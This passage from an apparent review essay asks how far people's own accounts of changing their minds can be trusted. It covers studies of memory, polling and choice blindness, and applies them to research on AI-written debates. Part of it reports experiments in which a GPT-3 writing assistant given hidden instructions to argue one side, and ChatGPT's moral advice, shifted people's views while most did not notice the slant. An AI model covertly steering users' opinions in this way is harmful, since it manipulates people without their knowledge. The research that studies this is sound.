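That figure exaggerates the error. Wolfe and Williams had recruited only people with strong beliefs, whose ratings would have drifted toward the middle anyway. Even students who read a text supporting their own side moved 0.42 points toward the middle. Comparing the two texts removes most of this drift. Reading the opposing text instead of the supporting one moved students' beliefs by 1.37 points (1.79 − 0.42) and their memories of the original belief by 0.93 points (1.35 − 0.42). Memory therefore moved about two thirds as far as belief did in this experiment, and 62 percent as far in the second.

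Students who understood and remembered the text better were no more accurate in recalling their earlier beliefs. Wolfe and Williams suggest that people reconstruct an earlier belief from whatever comes to mind now, which is mostly the text after they have read 1,900 words on spanking. People may also assume that their opinions are stable and report their current view as their old one. The students reported their current belief just before recalling the original, as some of Bem and McConnell's students had, but Wolfe and Williams later reversed the order and found no difference.

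These students had six to eleven weeks to forget their first answer. In most of the AI experiments, only minutes separate the two ratings, so the error is probably smaller there.

People can also report changes that never happened because they misremember their earlier views. In several older experiments, people read evidence on both sides of a controversy such as the death penalty. When asked how their views had changed, they tended to say they had become more extreme, but ratings taken before and after usually showed no such shift. A study of two-sided AI summaries that relied on people's own estimates could therefore wrongly conclude that the summaries made people more extreme.

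### Asking directly about change

People often overstate how much their views have changed when pollsters ask about change directly, even though they should understate it if they remember their old view as similar to their new one.

Before Alabama's 2017 election for the US Senate, a polling firm asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine percent said more likely. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that most of these voters were telling the pollster that they supported Moore anyway. Psychologists call it response substitution when people use the question they are asked to answer one they would rather have been asked.

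To test the explanation, Graham and Coppock let some people state how much they supported a candidate or policy before asking whether a piece of information had changed their view. The share reporting any change fell by 10 percentage points. Once people had stated their opinion, they had less need to use the change question to express it.

A change question is also hard to answer honestly. The effect of information on a person's position is the difference between the position they hold knowing it and the one they would hold without it. A change question asks whether that difference is positive, negative or zero, so the person has to work out both positions and compare them in one step. Graham and Coppock propose a counterfactual format in which people first say where they stand, then where they would have stood if they hadn't known the information. The researcher then subtracts the second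 answer from the first.

Randomised experiments compared both formats. One measured support, on a scale from 1 to 7, for Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment.

| Method | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about change | 87% less likely to support him | 24% less likely, 57% no change |
| Counterfactual format | −0.49 points | −1.07 points |
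| Randomised experiment | +0.02 points | −2.01 points |

By their own account, Democrats had turned against Cornish and most Republicans hadn't moved. The experiment found that his support fell among Republicans but not among Democrats, who presumably had little support to withdraw. The counterfactual answers correctly showed a larger loss among Republicans, but only about half of what the experiment found, and they also showed a loss among Democrats.

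Across ten pieces of information and two parties, the direct question gave the wrong direction for the effect in 12 of 20 comparisons, and the counterfactual format did so in three. *Errata*, a later note correcting the article, reports that in two of those three, neither the counterfactual estimate nor the experimental one differed reliably from zero. Many of the true effects were close to zero, where the estimated direction is partly luck, and random guessing would be wrong about half the time. The 12 errors therefore suggest that the direct question carried little information about direction. The counterfactual format carried a good deal, though its estimates still differed significantly from the experiment's in six of the 20 comparisons.

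Self-reports can also be badly wrong about events people care about. In spring 2024, about one in ten of Donald Trump's supporters said they wouldn't vote for him if a New York court found him guilty. After the conviction, repeated surveys of the same people found almost no loss of support. When asked directly, about 60 percent of his supporters, who were already planning to vote for him, said the verdict had made them much more likely to do so.

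A study of AI-written debates could use the counterfactual format by asking people where they stand on the charge and where they would stand if they hadn't read the debate. That would be better than asking whether the debate changed their view, the kind of question to which 44 percent of DeliberationBench's participants answered yes. But it would still measure what people believe about their own change, so a rating recorded beforehand is better wherever researchers can get one, even though it may make people slightly less willing to change their position.

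Poor memory hides change, while response substitution can exaggerate it or reverse its direction, so no general correction works for self-reports.

### Whether people know why

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their own judgements. When asked for a reason, they offer a plausible cause, much as an outsider would.

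One of their experiments is unusually similar to asking people which argument in a debate changed their mind. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. Some read the whole extract. For others, the researchers cut a passage describing the mess in the baby's cot, a passage describing the baby's appearance, or both. Everyone rated the extract's emotional impact. The researchers then showed them the two passages and asked how each had affected that impact, or would have affected it if they had read it.

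Cutting the passages made no detectable difference to the ratings, yet most students who had read the passage about the cot said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the passages predicted nearly the same effects that the others reported, so the readers' reports seemed no more accurate than guesses.

The experiment leaves some room for doubt, because a passage could have moved some readers and distracted others, with no difference on average. Each student also saw only one version, so none could compare them. But someone who credits one argument in a debate has also seen only one version of that debate and can't compare either. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people will often be right, because the real cause is often the obvious one. For example, someone who changes their mind about a charge after learning that it doubled traffic deaths somewhere doesn't need special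 insight to name the reason.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found that people readily give reasons for a view they never expressed. They asked 160 people in Sweden to rate moral statements on a paper survey, such as that large-scale government monitoring of email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism should be forbidden. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed altered versions underneath. The ratings stayed the same, but two statements now had the opposite meaning, so a person who had agreed with a ban appeared to have agreed that such monitoring was permissible.

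The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one of the two reversed statements, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

The trick shows that a sincere and fluent explanation can follow from a false belief about one's own position. If someone's rating goes from 3 to 5 only because they marked the wrong number, and a researcher asks why it changed, they may well give a sensible answer. But the trick doesn't show that people's reasons are usually invented. People have good reason to trust a form in their own handwriting, and some may have noticed something odd and kept quiet.

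### When people's accounts are more reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that researchers had been asking people to explain their thoughts rather than report them. People can report what they are attending to during a task, or immediately afterwards while they still remember it. They do much worse when asked later why they did something, because the reason may never have been in their attention, and then they have to infer it. Many of the failures that Nisbett and Wilson collected came from questions of this kind.

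That suggests asking people to think aloud as they read AI-written debates. A participant who says "I hadn't thought of that" on reaching the paragraph about night buses gives better evidence than one who mentions buses in an interview an hour later, roughly as long as some of Shi and colleagues' participants waited. The remark is still only evidence of what caught the reader's attention, and doesn't establish that the paragraph changed their rating.

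Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) tried to improve people's later reports of their choices. They repeated an earlier choice-blindness experiment in which people picked the more attractive of two faces, were handed the other photograph by sleight of hand, and explained a choice they hadn't made. In the original, people missed about 80 percent of the swaps. In the repeat, a trained interviewer guided people through some of their choices, asking them to relive the moment and describe what they had looked at and in what order, without asking why. With this help, people detected 80 percent of the swaps.

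The improvement is large, though the study was small. People became better at knowing which face they had chosen, perhaps simply because a long conversation about a face makes it easier to remember. But a person could describe every step of a decision accurately and still not know that the photograph's position on the table had influenced their choice.

In *"I must have been confused." Thinking about thinking in refugee status decision-making*, Hynie, O'Hagan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 108 studies of people's insight into their own thinking. They did so because officials often disbelieve asylum seekers who can't explain their own memories or decisions. They found that people are rarely completely unaware of how they reach a judgement, but that their accounts can be incomplete or wrong. The review describes the research without assessing its quality, and many of the studies compare people's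 confidence with their performance on a test, which is different from asking them why they changed their mind. It also gives no error rate that a researcher could apply to an interview about AI.

### Noticing the influence of an AI

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment on whether people notice an AI shifting their views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, they asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others received suggestions from a writing assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-3 and had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

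In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinion in the other direction, and each effect was about 0.2 standard deviations.

Most users didn't think the assistant had influenced them. Only 34 percent of those whose view it supported, and about 20 percent of those whose view it opposed, agreed that it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of its influence. They may be right, but these figures don't establish it, because an average shift of this size could come from one user in ten changing their answer. In that case, most of the people who denied any influence were right.

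The evidence that users missed the slant is stronger. Of the full sentences the assistant suggested, 86 percent supported its assigned side. More than half of the users whose opinion it opposed still agreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", and 30 percent disagreed. Some of those who agreed may have meant only that the suggestions were reasonable.

The experiment also happened to test people's memory. To avoid committing participants to an answer, the researchers waited until the end to ask what they had thought before the task. Random assignment should have made these earlier views the same in all groups, but within a few minutes people's recollections differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on which assistant they had used. If that figure, like the 0.2, compares an assistant with no assistant, people's memories of their opinions shifted about two thirds as far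 as the opinions themselves, the same proportion as in the spanking experiments.

It also undermines the comparison between the 34 and the 20 percent. The researchers used users' remembered views to decide whether an assistant shared their opinion. A user whom the assistant had persuaded might remember having agreed with it all along, and the researchers would then have counted that user as someone whose opinion the assistant shared.

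Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran similar experiments on issues such as the death penalty and standardised testing in schools. Biased suggestions again changed people's attitudes, and warning them about the bias did not prevent the shift.

Krügel and colleagues (2023) asked participants whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, after showing them moral advice from ChatGPT that argued for or against. The advice shifted participants' judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Eighty percent said they would have judged the same way without it.

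Krügel and colleagues could check that claim because they had assigned the advice at random. If people knew what they would have thought on their own, their answers should not have depended on which advice they read, but they leaned toward it. This is stronger evidence of unawareness than the writing study offers. It also shows that asking a counterfactual question doesn't avoid the problem of memory, because people who have absorbed an argument find it hard to imagine what they would think without it.

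Both experiments used early models and one-sided material. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that exposed people to several viewpoints and asked for their positions and their own account of any change. In it, 181 Americans voted on three workplace policies, such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour. As in the Agora experiment, an AI interviewer had recorded people's views and experiences. About half the participants explored the recordings on an interactive map that ran from opponents to supporters.

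Among people who hadn't been interviewed, those who saw the map reported changing their positions more than those who didn't, by 0.32 standard deviations (p = 0.08). The two groups' measured support for the policies differed by only 0.10 (p = 0.32). Taken at face value, these results suggest that people thought they had changed their positions when they hadn't.

The self-reports may have been accurate, because the study's design could have hidden real changes of mind. Fulay and colleagues always showed participants a decision that went against their vote, along with a selection of people who mostly disagreed with them. If this persuaded anyone, supporters of a policy would have become less favourable and opponents more so, and these shifts could have cancelled out in the average. Comparing each person's reported change with the size of their measured change would settle the matter, and the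 researchers collected both.

In their interviews, one participant said that hearing a healthcare worker describe staff shortages made them reconsider a preference for hiring locally. Another said that knowing someone's background explained their view, "but I still disagree". People also seem to define learning broadly. Those who had talked to the AI interviewer said they had learned more about the topics, although it had only asked about their own lives and opinions.

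Self-reports can mislead when a study has nothing to check them against. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented the same five arguments for recycling or for public transport as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. People who played the game said they had learned less than people who read the essay, but scored higher on a quiz a day later.

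Alavi and colleagues measured attitude change by how much people felt they had changed. The chatbot did best on the subjective measures, and it may well have been the most persuasive format. But on learning, the only outcome with an objective test, people's impressions ranked the essay and the game in the opposite order from their test results. The study doesn't rule out the same mistake about attitudes.

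### Weighing a reported reason

People's explanations for changing their minds are still worth considering as first-hand hypotheses. Four questions help to judge how far to trust each one.

1. Did anyone record the person's position beforehand?
2. Did the person give the reason before anybody suggested one?
3. Does the reason fit what the person actually saw?
4. If researchers remove that material for some people at random, does the shift shrink?

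In an invented example, Maya rates a congestion charge 2 on a 7-point scale and lists the arguments she knows. She then reads an AI-written debate between an economist and a nurse, and raises her rating to 4. In an empty box below the scale, she writes, "I didn't realise the money would pay for night buses."

The record of Maya's first rating shows how far her rating moved. Without it, she might wrongly remember having started at 3 and tell an interviewer that she had hardly moved. Her second rating could still be careless, but if only 40 of 1,000 similar opponents move two points after reading nothing, her change is unlikely to be a slip.

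Her answer also passes the second test, because she wrote it in an empty box straight after the rating. It would have been less trustworthy if the researcher had offered a list with "new information" at the top, or had spent ten minutes asking about the personas first. An empty box reduces demand effects but doesn't remove them.

For the third, the researcher checks the transcript. The nurse did say that the charge would fund night buses, the point favours the side Maya moved toward, and it wasn't on her earlier list. If the debate had never mentioned buses, her explanation would have failed this check. Passing it proves much less than failing it would, since Updike's readers also named passages that were on the page.

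Answering the fourth question requires a new experiment. Researchers give 1,000 opponents the full debate and another 1,000 a version in which a neutral passage of the same length replaces the one about buses. In the first group, 300 people move at least two points toward the charge, compared with 200 in the second. The difference of 10 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 14, so the passage about buses has an effect, but most of the movement happens without it.

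If the passage discouraged nobody from supporting the charge, then about 100 of the 300 people who changed their position would not have done so without it. If we know nothing else about one of these 300 people, the chance that the passage made the difference is about one in three. The chance may be higher for Maya, because she named the passage and passed the other tests.

The researchers can check whether crediting the buses means anything by counting how many people did so. If 120 of the 300 credited them, most of those people could be right. If 250 did, at least 150 of them would have changed their position anyway, and Maya's explanation would deserve much less confidence.

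Even then, she might be right about what changed her mind. If the passage persuaded her but another argument would have done so in its absence, removing the passage would leave her final rating unchanged. This kind of experiment can show how many people needed an argument, but not which of several sufficient arguments persuaded a particular reader.
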